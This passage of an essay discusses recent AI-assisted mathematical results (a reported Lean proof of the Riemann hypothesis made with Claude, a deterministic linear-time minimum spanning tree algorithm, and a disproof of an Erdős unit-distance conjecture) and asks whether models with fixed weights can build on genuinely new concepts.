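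The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes up to n follows a simple formula. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. At 500 tokens per page, that is 125 million tokens, 125 times the size of a million-token context window. Claude cannot have had the whole proof in its context at once, so it must have carried results from one part of the work to the next in files, in its weights, or both.

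Files would work unusually well here because once Lean has accepted a result, later steps need only its statement, which may take a few lines even if the proof takes hundreds of pages. A model can then build on the result without reworking the proof, much as a person uses a compiled rule, except that the result is stored as text. So a very long argument does not by itself require new weights.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to extract the proof's ideas and explain them in their own way. Until they do, nobody can say whether the proof contains important new concepts or an enormous amount of work with old ones. Its length is slight evidence that it mostly uses old concepts, because good new ones usually make proofs shorter. It is also unclear which ideas came from Claude and which from Alpöge,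 who describes the discovery as joint work.

### Discoveries that people have already built on

It is hard to find out what happened to the internal models' weights. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used a released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to solve a problem about minimum spanning trees that had been open for decades. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects them all. The researchers' algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices.

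Aaronson quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual help from people. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the ideas, which shows that people could understand them well enough to improve the presentation. Outside users of a released model do not normally change its weights, so this is the clearest case of an important discovery by a model with fixed weights.

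The algorithm is less useful as a test of whether a model can build on new concepts. Spanning trees are a standard topic in computer science, and Astra will have learned much about them in training. It could have found the algorithm by combining known techniques, and Byrnes accepts that models can do this.

An earlier discovery seems to have worked this way. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, so they clearly found the approach useful. But the ideas were already known in mathematics, even though they were new to this problem, and a model could have learned all of them in training.
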